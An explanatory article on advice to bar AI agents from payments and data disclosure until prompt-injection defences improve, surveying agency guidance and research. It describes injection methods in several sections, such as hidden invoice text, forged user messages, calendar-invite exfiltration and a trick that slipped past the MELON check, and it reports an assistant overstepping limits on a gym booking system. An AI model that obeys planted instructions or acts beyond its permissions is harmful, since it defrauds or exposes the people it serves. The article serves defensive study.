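# Keeping AI agents from spending money or disclosing sensitive data until defences improve, and monitoring what they do

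## What is the advice, and who gives it?

An AI agent uses a language model to choose actions and carries them out through software tools, such as an email account, a customer database or a payment service. Outsiders can misdirect an agent by planting instructions in a web page or an email, which the agent may follow as if its user had written them. Agents also misjudge tasks without outside interference. Nobody has yet found a reliable defence, so security researchers and, more recently, government agencies advise organisations to keep agents from actions such as spending money or disclosing sensitive information until defences improve. They also advise monitoring agents continuously for unusual behaviour.

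### An assistant in an office

Suppose a company runs an assistant that reads incoming email, looks up customer records, sends email and can pay invoices from a company account. When a supplier's invoice arrives, the language model reads it and produces a tool call, which is a structured request to pay a given amount to a given account. The model produces only text, so ordinary software recognises the request, passes it to the payment service and returns the result as text, which the model uses to work out the next step. Unlike a chatbot that drafts replies for a person to send, this assistant sends them itself.

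A language model receives everything it works from as one run of text, including the developer's instructions, the user's request and the body of any email it has just opened. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that the model only predicts the next token, or fragment of text, and makes no inherent distinction between data and instructions. A job applicant can therefore hide a sentence in a CV telling the recruiter's software to approve the candidate, and the software may do so. Similarly, an email that looks like a routine invoice might contain white text on a white background that gives a "new" account number for the supplier or tells the assistant to forward the customer list.

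This attack is a form of prompt injection. It is called indirect because the attacker never has direct access to the system and only writes something that the system will later read. The danger comes from untrusted content, which is any text or image that someone other than the user or operator could have written. Most of what an assistant sees is untrusted if its job is to read the company's email.

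People often confuse prompt injection with jailbreaking. Simon Willison (2024), the software developer who named prompt injection, uses "jailbreaking" only for attempts to get past a model's built-in safety filters. He defines prompt injection as an attack on an application, possible only when the application combines trusted text from its developer with untrusted text from elsewhere. Someone who jailbreaks a model usually wants an answer that its makers trained it to refuse, such as instructions for a bomb. But paying invoices is part of the office assistant's ordinary work. A fraudulent payment is wrong because of who wrote the instruction, which may not be clear from its wording.

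Least privilege, an older idea from computer security, means giving a program or person only the access required for the current task. An AI assistant sorting email needs to read the inbox but does not need the payment tool. Without that tool, it cannot pay anyone, even if an email contains instructions to do so.

### Restriction, monitoring and the word "until"

In February 2024, four computer scientists at the University of California, Berkeley, gave this advice in *Generative AI Security* (Zhu, Mu and colleagues, 2024). They recommended continuous monitoring for anomalous behaviour and "not allowing GenAI models to take or cause high-sensitivity actions", such as spending money or disclosing sensitive information. The recommendation was to hold until researchers discovered more effective defences.

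Restriction limits the damage when an attack gets through. Monitoring covers the actions the company still allows, and gives the company a chance to notice an attack while the attacker is still trying. The verb "cause" makes the restriction much broader. An assistant without a payment tool can still cause a payment if it can email the accounts department's software and that software pays any request in the right format.

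Zhu and colleagues give two examples of high sensitivity but no general test for it, and they don't say how effective a defence would have to be. They also doubt one obvious way to carry out the restriction, which is to limit an assistant to the data and tools it needs. Because users make open-ended requests, a developer can hardly list those needs in advance, and they expect that limiting access will typically be difficult or impossible. Their advice is compatible with this doubt, though only just, because a company can bar its assistant from the payment tool in all circumstances without working out the right permissions for every task. Disclosure is harder to bar that way, since an assistant that reads customer records and sends email already has everything it needs to leak those records. Meta's Agents Rule of Two, which Willison (2025) quotes with approval in *Prompt injection*, deals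 with combinations of this kind and is also meant to apply only until a condition is met.

Sensitive data can leak without an attacker. Zhu and colleagues warn that language models are bad at keeping data confidential, and that a model will occasionally reveal an individual's details when a user puts confidential records into a prompt and expects only totals and summaries back. The office assistant could do the same in a routine reply to a customer.

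### The guidance from six cyber agencies

Governments gave the advice much more weight on 1 May 2026, when the Australian Signals Directorate published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. Six agencies in five countries wrote it: the Directorate's cyber security centre, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the National Security Agency in the United States, and the national cyber security centres of Canada, New Zealand and the UK. They recommend that governments, critical infrastructure operators and industry use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and never give them broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems. They also suggest asking whether a repetitive task needs an agent or needs to be done at all.

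Taken literally, the advice means the office assistant may sort email and draft routine replies, but may not access the company account or most of the customer records.

One of the agencies' hypothetical scenarios closely resembles that office. A company lets an agent handle procurement approvals and correspondence with vendors. To reduce friction, it gives the agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and checks those permissions only once, at deployment. An attacker then compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow, gains all the agent's permissions, and uses them to alter contracts and approve payments. No alert goes off, because each action runs under the identity of a trusted agent and the logs look legitimate. Security engineers call this pattern a confused deputy, in which someone with little authority gets a program with more authority to act on their behalf.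 Least privilege would have kept the losses small. Monitoring would have helped only if it checked whether each action made sense, as well as who took it.

The agencies ask operators to monitor all of an agent's operations, including its tool calls, internal steps and any changes in its privileges, as well as its inputs and outputs. They also ask operators to compare the agent's live behaviour with fixed rules or with a baseline, a record of how it normally behaves, so that a departure raises an alert or pauses the agent.

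The agencies' condition for relaxing these limits is broader than the Berkeley paper's. "Until security practices, evaluation methods and standards mature", they say, organisations should assume that agents may behave unexpectedly, and should put reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency. A better filter for malicious email would not meet that condition by itself. Someone would also have to show that the filter works, and the agencies consider current evaluation methods so patchy that it is nearly impossible to validate an agent's security reliably.

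The agencies' later recommendations are more permissive than their opening one. They tell operators to require human approval before any high-impact action, to issue temporary credentials for privileged actions and, where the stakes are high, to require both a person's approval and agreement among several agents. These rules would have little purpose if agents were never used for high-impact actions. The agencies most likely mean that organisations should start with low-risk work, because they also recommend deploying agents in phases, expanding access and autonomy when continuous evaluation supports it and reducing them after failures. The guidance is general advice and is not binding. A company that lets its assistant pay invoices, but only after a person approves each payment, goes against the opening recommendation and follows the later ones.

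### The version for individuals

An incident that involved no attacker prompted the advice for private users. On 10 August 2026, ABC News in Australia reported that an AI assistant had changed a gym's booking system without approval to reserve classes further ahead than the gym allowed. It had also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo the change. The next day, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) advised individuals to restrict agents to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and to withhold broad access and decision-making authority. It also advised them to review, approve and monitor what agents do, particularly where other people or outside services are involved.

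The advice for private users is in substance the same as the guidance for organisations. But private users have no security team and no baseline to compare the agent's behaviour against, so they have to monitor the agent themselves.

The gym case also shows a weakness in "low-risk" as a test. Booking an exercise class is about as low-risk and non-sensitive as a task can be, so someone following that part of the advice would still have given it to the agent. Requiring approval for each step might have saved the other customer's place. The Directorate classes the behaviour as specification gaming, in which an agent reaches its objective by a shortcut that conflicts with what the user intended. A perfect defence against prompt injection would not have prevented it, nor would it stop the office assistant from paying an invoice twice because a reminder looked like a new bill. If the restrictions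 are to last "until defences improve", agents' judgement has to improve as well as their resistance to attack.

### The AI Now Institute's stricter position

The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry, thinks advice that allows supervised use is too lenient. Two of its researchers, Boyan Milanov and Heidy Khlaaf, had agents inspect untrusted open-source code for security problems, a use that vendors advertise heavily. They planted instructions in the material, and agents built by Anthropic and OpenAI ran malicious commands on the user's machine despite their built-in safeguards.

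The institute therefore makes two recommendations. The first is that organisations should not use agents in sensitive contexts such as cyber defence, national security and critical infrastructure. The second is that elsewhere they should avoid any agent that takes in untrusted data while it can run arbitrary code or reach security-critical systems, which by the institute's definition include remote services. It also says they should avoid any agent whose output feeds a security-critical decision or an automated process that does not clean its input. The office assistant reads email from strangers and can reach a payment service, so it very probably falls under the second recommendation even if the company never lets it run code.

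The institute argues that requiring human approval would not be enough, because people who work under time pressure come to trust the machine's suggestions and tire of its requests for permission, until their approval means little. This is its main disagreement with the six agencies, which rely on human approval for high-impact actions. The agencies' audience includes the same critical infrastructure operators that the institute says should refrain. The two sides also disagree about where a solution could come from. The agencies expect practices and standards to mature, while the institute holds that the flaw lies in the architecture of present models and cannot be repaired within the model.

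The demonstration supports only part of this. It shows that particular coding agents failed at a particular job, with serious consequences. The institute's broader claim, that there is probably a way to compromise any use of an agent, rests on the argument about architecture. The institute does not completely rule out deployment, since it asks governments to reconsider it until they can fully account for the risks.

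### How the advice took shape

The advice to wait for better defences came before the advice to restrict spending and disclosure. In September 2022, within days of naming prompt injection, Willison (2022) suggested in *You can’t solve AI security problems with more AI* that developers should perhaps not build some systems until a robust solution existed, and that a human might need to be in the loop where the consequences could be particularly dangerous. He did not mention money or confidential data. His examples were a translation program and a Twitter bot, and the harm such programs could do was mostly embarrassment.

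In July 2023, Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) published a warning, *Indirect Prompt Injections*, which treated such attacks as exploiting an intrinsic weakness of the language models that companies build into applications. According to the German research centre CISPA, the office asked those companies to analyse the risks systematically.

The discussion turned to money on 30 August 2023, when David C, in *Exercise caution when building off LLMs*, imagined a bank whose customers can ask an assistant about their finances and give it instructions. An attacker sends a customer a transaction request with a prompt injection hidden in the reference field. When the customer later asks whether they are spending more this month, the assistant reads through the transactions, and the hidden text makes it send the customer's money to the attacker. David C compared language models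 to beta software, which a company would not yet fully trust and might not let handle customers' transactions. He urged organisations to design their systems so that they could accept the worst outcome that the model's permissions allow.

Willison had worried about the disclosure of sensitive data. Popular Science's *Cybersecurity experts are warning about a new type of AI attack* retells his example of Marvin, an email assistant that receives a message telling it to search for password resets, forward them to an attacker and delete the evidence. In *Recommendations to help mitigate prompt injection*, published in December, Willison (2023) advised developers to assume that no fix was coming soon, and that anyone who could get text into a system could trigger any action the model could take. They should therefore limit the "blast radius", the damage that a successful attack can do, and close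 every route by which private data could leave once untrusted content had mixed with it. Data can even leave through the user, because an injected instruction can make the assistant encode private data as gibberish and display a false error message asking the user to paste it into an attacker's website.

The Berkeley paper followed two months later. It appears to be the earliest explicit statement that models should not spend money or disclose sensitive information until defences improve. But parts of that advice were already circulating, and the six agencies do not list the paper among their related resources, so the advice has no evident single author.

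How long the interim will last became less clear in late 2025. In October OpenAI's chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, called prompt injection an unsolved problem, in a post that Willison reproduces. In December David C went further and said he thought it quite possible that prompt injection will never have a proper remedy. SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form becomes a command to a database, does have one, because developers can force the database to treat the text as data. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) offers a proof that no finite set of guardrails can stop every adversarial prompt.

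David C therefore recommends a design rule that can be applied without waiting for a fix. When a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. While the office assistant reads a stranger's email, it would have only the access the company would give that stranger, so it could not use the payment account or see the customer records. Some risk would remain, and he suggests that a language model may be the wrong tool for systems that cannot tolerate it.

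## Why are existing defences not considered good enough?

Developers already defend agents against prompt injection by training models to ignore instructions in untrusted content, filtering their inputs and adding warnings to their prompts. Many of these defences stopped nearly every attack in their inventors' published tests. But they do much worse against attackers who know how the defences work and keep trying, which is the main reason researchers advise against giving an agent access to a bank account.

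### Why training and filters leave gaps

A language model receives its input as a single run of text, in which software marks whether each part came from the developer, the user or a tool. Training teaches the model to give some markers more weight than others. But the markers are themselves text, and only training makes the model follow them, so an attacker can imitate them. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a public competition in which people tried to make agents break their rules. One of the most common tricks was to wrap new "system" instructions in imitation markers, and variants of it worked on every model.

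The software can also apply the wrong label. In *LivePI*, Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban (2026) tested OpenClaw, an agent that people connect to their own email, chat and files. Its software labelled messages from anyone in a group chat as if they came from the user. All 15 of their group-chat attacks worked on all five models they tried. Training a model to distrust strangers does little good if the software labels a stranger's message as the user's.

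Developers train a model against injection by showing it many examples of planted instructions and adjusting it to be less likely to obey them. This also makes the model less likely to obey similar instructions, but it does not give the model a fixed rule against obeying planted instructions, so an attack that differs enough from the examples may still work.

Training against prompt injection can even make an agent's decisions worse. In *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) compared Meta's Llama 3.3 with Meta SecAlign, a version of it with this training. Each model acted as an email assistant for a user who had asked only for a summary. When emails falsely claimed that the assistant already had permission to reply, Llama replied to 54% of them and SecAlign to 88%. One explanation they offer is that the training suppressed reactions to the typical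 wording of injections, which these emails did not contain. On a separate set of 4,300 human-written injections, neither model sent anything, but SecAlign warned the user about only 55%, compared with 90% for Llama.

A filter is a separate program, usually a smaller trained model, that scores a text as safe or unsafe before the agent acts on it. It is typically given the email but not the user's request, which can determine whether an action is right or wrong. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested two versions of Meta's Prompt Guard filter on 8,400 business emails, half of which contained a false claim of permission. The two filters rated a randomly chosen email with a false claim as more suspicious than a randomly chosen harmless one 43% and 59% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

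A company could make its filter stricter, but this would raise the false-positive rate, the share of harmless emails that the filter flags. A company that keeps losing genuine invoices will probably loosen the filter again.

### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

In the most thorough test of such defences, *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), a group that included researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, examined twelve recent defences. The inventors of these defences had mostly tested them against fixed lists of old attacks, or with automated methods that took no account of the defence. Nasr and colleagues instead used adaptive attacks, in which the attacker knows about the defence and revises the attack until it succeeds.

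Most of their attacks ran in a loop: a language model proposed several candidate texts, the researchers' software scored how close each came to success, and the model revised the most promising ones. In one version, the attacking model was also trained on these scores. The group also held an online competition in which more than 500 people attacked some of the defences by hand.

| Defence | How it works | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
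|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Mark off the trusted text, or repeat the user's request after the untrusted text | Over 95% (as low as 1% with fixed attacks) |
| RPO | Adds a safety prompt optimised against known attacks | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers, StruQ | Train the model on examples of attacks | 100% |
| Meta SecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 96% (2% with fixed attacks) |
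| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Filter the text | Over 90% |
| PIGuard | Filters the text | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether a model can still repeat a secret word after reading the text | Bypassed in every test |
| MELON | Runs the task again without the user's request and flags any tool call that recurs | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

The attack on MELON shows that knowing how a defence works can help an attacker get around it. MELON runs the agent a second time with instructions only to summarise what it has read, so a tool call that appears in both runs must have come from the untrusted text. The attacking program added a sentence telling any system that was only summarising to ignore the malicious instructions. The agent then ignored them during the check but followed them during the real task.

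Other successful attacks looked like routine office messages. One that got past the Protect AI filter cited a company policy requiring staff to log every calendar change by deleting a certain file. A filter that blocked this message would also block many genuine ones.

These figures probably overstate the danger from an ordinary fraudster. The researchers set no tight limit on computing power, and when their program attacked a filter, it could see the filter's confidence score after each attempt, which a stranger emailing an office could not. But the human attackers had only limited information about their targets, and on a selected subset of the tests they succeeded as a group every time, compared with 69% of the time for the automated search. The table can't be used to rank the defences, because each faced its own set of tests.

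Nasr and colleagues do not recommend abandoning filters, which stop unsophisticated attacks and are easy to install. Their complaint is that, although a test can show that a defence is broken, a defence may pass only because the attacks used to test it were weak.

### Attacks on complete agents

Zou and colleagues describe a competition that tested whole agents. In March and April 2025, almost 2,000 people tried about 1.8 million times to make agents break their rules, competing for prizes totalling $171,800. The agents ran on 22 models from the leading developers and worked with simulated tools in 44 realistic settings, such as shopping and handling medical records. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, and every model failed repeatedly on every kind of forbidden behaviour.

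Attackers who spoke to an agent directly succeeded in 5.7% of sessions, while those who planted instructions in material the agent would read succeeded in 27.1%. For forbidden actions taken through tools, the rates were 4.2% for direct attacks and 36.8% for planted instructions. An office assistant agent is exposed to planted instructions because its job is to read other people's emails and act on them. However, the attackers in these sessions were motivated by prizes, so the rates are a poor guide to how often the average malicious email would succeed.

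The organisers then selected 4,700 of the successful attacks and tried them on 19 models, including two that had not taken part. Depending on the model, between 20% and 60% of the forbidden behaviours took only one attempt to produce. After ten attempts, most models had produced nearly all of them. Larger and more capable models were not consistently safer, so a company can't count on the next model to solve the problem.

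All of those models date from 2025 or earlier. Zhao and colleagues tested newer ones in early 2026, on a real machine with working email, chat and cryptocurrency accounts that they controlled. They used 169 attacks, including attempts to make the models send a summary of the user's inbox to an outsider or transfer cryptocurrency. The overall success rate ranged from 10.7% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 29.6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

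Email was one of the safer routes. Of 50 attacks by email, one succeeded against Claude Opus 4.6 and ten against GPT-5.3-Codex. Claude's result is good, but 50 attacks are too few to distinguish a true success rate of 1% from one of 5%. The researchers also ran each attack only once and did not revise those that failed, so an attacker who adapted would probably do better.

They also tested their own defence on GPT-5.3-Codex, and no attack succeeded. The defence combined a text filter with a check on each tool call, which could block the call or send it to a person. They say they designed it for the attacks in their test and do not claim that it protects in general. Given what happened with the twelve defences, a perfect score against a fixed list of attacks should not reassure anyone much.

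Developers have started to test more realistically. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, a public report on the models' abilities and risks, includes results on the competition's attacks. According to Zhao and colleagues, it also covers adaptive attacks on agents that write code, operate a computer or browse the web.

### Why a low success rate is not low enough

An attacker can send many emails at almost no cost. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, all n of them fail with probability (1 − p)^n, so the probability of at least one success is

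1 − (1 − p)^n.

If p is 1% and the attacker makes 100 attempts, the probability that they all fail is 0.99^100, or about 37%. The attacker therefore has about a 63% chance of getting through at least once.

If a company expects 10,000 malicious emails and wants at most a 1% risk that any of them succeeds, each email's chance of success must be no more than about one in a million. Confirming such a low rate by testing is almost impossible, because a tester would have to send about three million independent attacks with no successes to be 95% confident of it.

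Real attempts are not independent, so the formula can overestimate or underestimate the risk. Suppose that 1% of possible wordings always work and the rest never do. Someone who picks one wording at random and sends it 100 times has a 1% chance of success, while someone who sends 100 different wordings has the 63% chance that the formula gives. The formula therefore overestimates the risk to a company that receives the same crude attack every day.

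Attackers who learn from failure succeed more often than they would if every attempt had the same chance of working. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write emails to trick an assistant, built on the same model, into sending a message that its user had not authorised. The researchers' original emails worked in 0.67% of 150 scenarios. The attacking model then had up to 45 attempts at each scenario, in three series of 15. With a constant 0.67% chance per attempt, it would have had a 26% chance of succeeding in each scenario, but it succeeded in 96.7% of them.

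Most of that gain came from better initial tactics, since the attacking model's first email already worked in 61.4% of cases. At that rate, 45 independent attempts would almost always succeed, but the attacks failed in five of the 150 scenarios, so some targets are harder than others. Unlike an outsider, the attacker also had the assistant's instructions and a third model's reports on how the assistant reacted to each email.

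Layers of defence also need to fail independently. Two filters that each miss 10% of attacks will together miss only 1% if an attack that fools one is no more likely than any other to fool the second. But an email that fools one model may well fool a second model that checks it. The best emails written against Claude Sonnet 4.6 also worked, unchanged, in 63.3% of cases on GPT-5.4 and 92.6% on Gemini 3 Pro. Zou and colleagues found that attacks carried over especially well between models from the same developer.

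### What attackers are doing on the public web

So far, real attackers seem to be less skilled than researchers. Google looked for injections in Common Crawl, a public archive of billions of web pages. SecurityWeek reports that the company searched for known patterns, then used its Gemini model and human reviewers to remove false positives. There were many of these because research papers and security articles quote injections to explain them.

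The genuine prompt injections Google found on web pages included harmless pranks, attempts to keep AI agents away from a site, efforts to influence search rankings and some malicious attacks. One kind of page contained instructions for AI assistants to delete every file on the user's machine, which Google thought unlikely to work. Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web* quotes Google describing most of the people responsible as website authors running experiments or pranks.

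Malicious injections nevertheless increased by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, according to the Google statement quoted in Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*. This growth rate does not measure how many pages carry such attacks or how many agents have obeyed them. The search could find only known patterns and left out social media. An attack on the office assistant would arrive by private email, which a web archive does not contain. Attackers also have little reason to refine their methods while few agents can pay them, but that would change if companies gave agents access to money.

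### The argument that context can always be forged

Some researchers think the weakness is permanent. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue that agents would remain vulnerable even if someone found a way to separate instructions from data, because agents often have to act on what an email tells them. They give the example of a request for a travel refund which mentions that the head of department has approved it. The statement about approval is not an instruction, but the agent should go ahead if it is true, and the email is a fraud if it is false. An agent that ignored every such statement would avoid the fraud but couldn't process the genuine refund.

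Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian base their argument on contextual integrity, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy, which holds that whether sharing information is appropriate depends on who sends it, who receives it, whom it is about, what kind of information it is and the conditions under which it is shared. They apply the same factors to an agent's actions, so an attacker needs to falsify only one of them. The most common successful trick in their experiment was to forge an earlier message from the user and quote it below the new email. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recognised a plainer version of one such email as a prompt injection, but it treated the forged quotation as the user's own words.

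An email might tell an AI assistant that a supplier has a new account number and that the finance director has approved the change. This may be true, or a fraudster may have written the same words. If the assistant has exactly the same information in both cases, it must pay with the same probability q in both. It therefore pays the fraudster with probability q and refuses the genuine supplier with probability 1 − q. These probabilities add up to 1, so at least one is 50% or more. For example, an assistant that pays only 10% of such fraudulent requests also refuses 90% of the genuine ones.

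The mathematics is correct, but it applies only if the two situations look identical to the assistant. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge that their theorem does not show that such a pair exists in every deployment, and that further verification can distinguish the two situations. For example, the assistant could ask the finance director or require her digital signature. The argument that the problem is permanent also depends on an informal claim that attackers can invent an unlimited range of contexts, while each method of verification covers only some of them.

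This is plausible for an assistant that handles all sorts of correspondence. It is less convincing for payments, where few facts matter and a company can check them outside the email. The theorem also isn't specific to AI, since a human clerk with the same forged email and no telephone would face the same dilemma. The argument gives a good reason not to let an agent pay based on an email alone, but it does not prove that agents must always be worse at this than staff.

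### Vassilev's theorem

Vassilev, whose proof appeared in *IEEE Security & Privacy* in May 2026, makes the stronger claim that his conclusion about finite sets of guardrails holds for every AI system, however it works. He uses "guardrails" to mean all the rules, filters and monitoring that are supposed to keep a system within its operator's policy. His employer, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), presents the result as proof that there will always be some prompt that makes an AI system disregard its rules.

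The proof adapts a version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem that the mathematician Gregory Chaitin published in 1974. Let Γ be the set of prompts that a given policy blocks. Vassilev argues that Γ is infinite, because anyone can make a blocked prompt longer by adding harmless words. Vassilev also uses a checker, a program that accepts a statement only if it is true and comes with a valid proof. The argument concerns statements of the form "every program that outputs x is longer than n", where x is a prompt in Γ and n is a number.

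Only finitely many programs have a length of n or less, and each outputs at most one prompt, so the statement is true of infinitely many prompts in Γ. Suppose a program searches through the prompts in Γ and all possible proofs until the checker accepts a proof of the statement for some x, then outputs that x. The program contains the number n, which takes about log₂ n bits, and some code of fixed length, so for a large enough n the whole program is shorter than n. If it ever output a prompt, that prompt would be the output of a program shorter than n, and the statement the checker had just accepted would be false. The search therefore never succeeds, so the checker cannot confirm the statement for any of the infinitely many prompts it is true of.

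Vassilev's proof does not establish the conclusion that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy. The checker fails to prove something about the length of the programs that could output a prompt, but a filter can block an email without information about that length. The proof also takes the prompt x from Γ, which by definition contains the prompts that the policy already blocks, so x has not evaded the policy.

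A filter that blocks every prompt shows the problem with Vassilev's proof. The filter has one rule, so it is finite, and its Γ contains all prompts. The proof applies to it as it does to any other policy, yet no prompt gets past it. Such a filter would be useless. If Vassilev means only guardrails on a system that still does its job, the proof needs a premise about how many harmless prompts the guardrails must let through, which it lacks.

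Vassilev gives a second version for real systems, which limit prompt length. The number of possible prompts is then finite, so a complete list of the harmful ones could exist in principle. He is right that no organisation has the resources to go through them all, but this is a practical obstacle rather than a logical one.

*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (Hasan, 2026) proves that any fixed verifier that never certifies a policy violation will also fail to certify some behaviour that does comply, once the behaviour is complex enough. A company that allowed only certified actions would therefore block some harmless ones, but the theorem does not imply that it would let harmful ones through.

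There seems to be no published criticism of Vassilev's proof so far, nor any reply from him to objections like these. His conclusion could still be true of any system flexible enough to be useful. He argues that natural language offers endless ways to disguise a harmful request, and he lists many, including poetry, role-play, excessive politeness and gradual escalation over a conversation. This informal argument fits the experiments better than the theorem does. It is a reason to doubt that anyone will ever recognise all malicious text, but it leaves open whether designs that separate instructions from data could make such recognition less important.

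### The three measures Vassilev recommends

Vassilev also gives practical advice that does not depend on the theorem. He recommends that organisations employ red teams, people who constantly look for new attacks before real attackers find them, and that developers keep updating the guardrails to block what the red teams find. He also recommends that organisations prepare for attacks that still succeed, by limiting the damage they can do and making sure that they can recover quickly. The aim is to make new attacks cost more to find than attackers can afford.

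It is uncertain whether searching and updating can achieve this for language models. An update can make known attacks useless and force attackers to look for new ones. But Nasr and colleagues found that training on known attacks gave hardly any protection against new ones. Attackers can also reuse an attack that works on several companies' models against many victims, which reduces the effort of finding it per victim.

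How much effort an attacker will make also depends on what there is to gain. Few people would work for weeks to trick an assistant that can only sort email, but more might if it could empty the company's bank account. Taking away the payment tool limits the damage from a successful attack and gives attackers less reason to look for one.

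## Which actions count as high sensitivity?

Taking the payment tool away from the office assistant is an easy decision, but the assistant's other tools are harder to judge because the Berkeley researchers' two examples, spending money and disclosing sensitive information, are not a general test. A more general definition of a highly sensitive action is one whose misuse would cause harm that is serious or hard to undo. To apply this definition, a company has to assess how large the harm could be, whether anyone could reverse it, who would suffer it and what else the agent can access.

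### Stakes, reversibility and affordances

Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* offers three criteria for deciding how closely automated systems should watch an agent while it acts. Its authors include academics and staff of OpenAI, Microsoft and GitHub. The same criteria can help a company decide which actions to forbid.

The stakes are how serious the consequences of a failure could be. They are high if an agent can reach sensitive personal or financial data, create legal liability through what it writes, affect someone's health or safety, or alter critical code. The Partnership's examples of low-stakes tasks are summarising, scheduling and writing content such as CVs and websites.

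Reversibility is how easily someone can correct a failure. The Partnership counts payments, deletions and sent messages as irreversible, and work in a closed-off test environment as reversible. Actions through another company's service fall in between, because that company decides what its users can undo.

An agent's affordances are what its design enables it to do. An agent that picks and combines its own tools, remembers earlier sessions and plans many steps ahead needs closer control than one that follows a set workflow. A company therefore can't rate an action without knowing which agent would take it. Sending an email, for example, is more dangerous when the assistant can also search customer records.

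The Partnership's tables do not combine the three factors into a single rating, and an action's stakes and reversibility often suggest different ratings. A thank-you email to a colleague can't be unsent, but the stakes are low. A change to critical code has high stakes, but a developer who makes it in a test copy can discard the copy.
Treating every irreversible action as highly sensitive would prevent the office assistant from sending any email.

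A simple calculation shows how the two fit together. Suppose that misuse of an action costs L, that the company notices in time with probability d, and that it can then recover a share r of the loss. The expected loss from a misuse is

L(1 − dr).

An action is reversible in a useful sense only if someone is likely to notice the mistake in time to correct it. If the assistant pays $10,000 to a fraudster, and the company notices in time to recover 80% of the money in half of such cases, the expected loss is $6,000. Similarly, a company can completely restore a deleted record from a backup, but not if it keeps backups for a month and discovers the deletion after two.

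In *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*, Huang and Zhou (2026) also sort actions by reversibility and by how much damage a mistake would do. They turn the result into a procedure in which some rules block dangerous actions unconditionally, others then allow low-risk ones, and any action the rules don't cover goes to a person. Because a company will not think of every action in advance, this keeps unforeseen actions from going through by default.

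It is difficult to decide how finely to categorise actions. If the categories are too coarse, the rules block harmless actions, but categories that are too fine require someone to keep a long list of distinctions up to date.

Commercial products differ in which actions they ask the user to approve. Huang and Zhou write that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, has five permission settings, ranging from asking about everything dangerous to asking about nothing. They also write that Codex CLI, OpenAI's programming agent, can work without asking because it runs in a sandbox, a closed-off environment that limits the damage it can do. A company that relies on permission settings has to sort actions correctly, while one that relies on a sandbox has to be sure that the agent's actions stay inside it.

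### Sorting the office assistant's actions

The table applies these criteria to the office assistant, along with a few actions that a company might add to its duties.

| Action | Harm if misused | Can the company undo it? | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft an email without sending it | None until someone sends it | Yes | Low |
| Look up a customer record | Little by itself, but the assistant now holds data that it could leak | Partly, by ending the session | Low, but it makes later messages more sensitive |
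| Invite a colleague to a meeting | Wasted time | Yes | Low |
| Invite an outsider to a meeting | Leaks whatever the invitation contains | It can cancel the meeting but cannot take back the text | High if the assistant has read private data |
| Send an email to a customer | Leaks data, misinforms the customer or commits the company to something | No | Low for a fixed acknowledgement, high if it contains personal data or a promise |
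| Delete a customer record | Loses information that the company or the customer needs | Only from a backup | High without a reliable backup, otherwise moderate |
| Change a supplier's account number | Sends later payments to a fraudster | Yes, until the next payment | High |
| Change a password | Locks staff out or lets an attacker in | Only if someone can still recover the account | High |
| Pay an invoice | Loses money | Often not | High |

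An assistant that resets a password can give an attacker control of the account, even though the reset itself neither spends money nor reveals anything. The attacker can then do everything the account permits, and may no longer need the assistant.

When an assistant changes a supplier's account number to a false one, no money moves and the change looks like routine data entry. The company loses money weeks later, when its accounts department pays a genuine invoice using that number. The Berkeley researchers' word "cause" covers this case, but a company that looked only for tools with "pay" in their names would miss it.

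Calendar actions are the least obvious to classify, because inviting an outsider to a meeting involves both scheduling and sending a communication. The Partnership lists scheduling as an example of low stakes and sending a communication as an example of an irreversible action.

### Why the effect matters more than the tool's name

A calendar service sends an invitation's title, description and guest list to every guest. Suppose a company forbids its assistant to email outsiders but lets it manage the calendar. An attacker could plant an instruction for the assistant to paste the customer list into a meeting's description and add the attacker as a guest. The data would leave the company just as it would in an email, but through a tool the company had classed as harmless.

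Even a tool for reading can send data out. An agent opens a web page by sending the page's address to the website, so an attacker who owns the site can ask the agent to open an address that includes a customer's name or account number. A company should therefore rate an action by what it could change and what data it could send out.

The effect also depends on what the agent has already done. In *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, Tallam (2026) notes that a series of actions can amount to exfiltration even though each is permitted. Permission software usually judges each request separately, so it can allow an agent to look up confidential data and then send it out in a message. Tallam argues that an agent that has read confidential material may need to lose the right to send messages outside the company for the rest of the session. For the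 office assistant, confirming a delivery date to a stranger therefore changes from a low-sensitivity action to a high-sensitivity one once it has opened the customer records.

Tallam tested only the core of the software that would make such decisions and left a trial with working agents for later. The case for judging sequences rests on the example's logic, which is sound, but no one has yet measured how many leaks the design would prevent in practice.

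Classifying actions by effect can be hard in practice. Software can read a tool's name with certainty, but the tool's effect may depend on the wording of a message or on how somebody else's website works, which the company can't inspect. One answer is to rate each tool by the worst effect it could have, and to lower the rating only for uses that ordinary software can recognise. The calendar tool would then count as highly sensitive unless every guest has a company email address. This cautious approach will also hold up some harmless invitations.

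### The cancelled place on a waiting list

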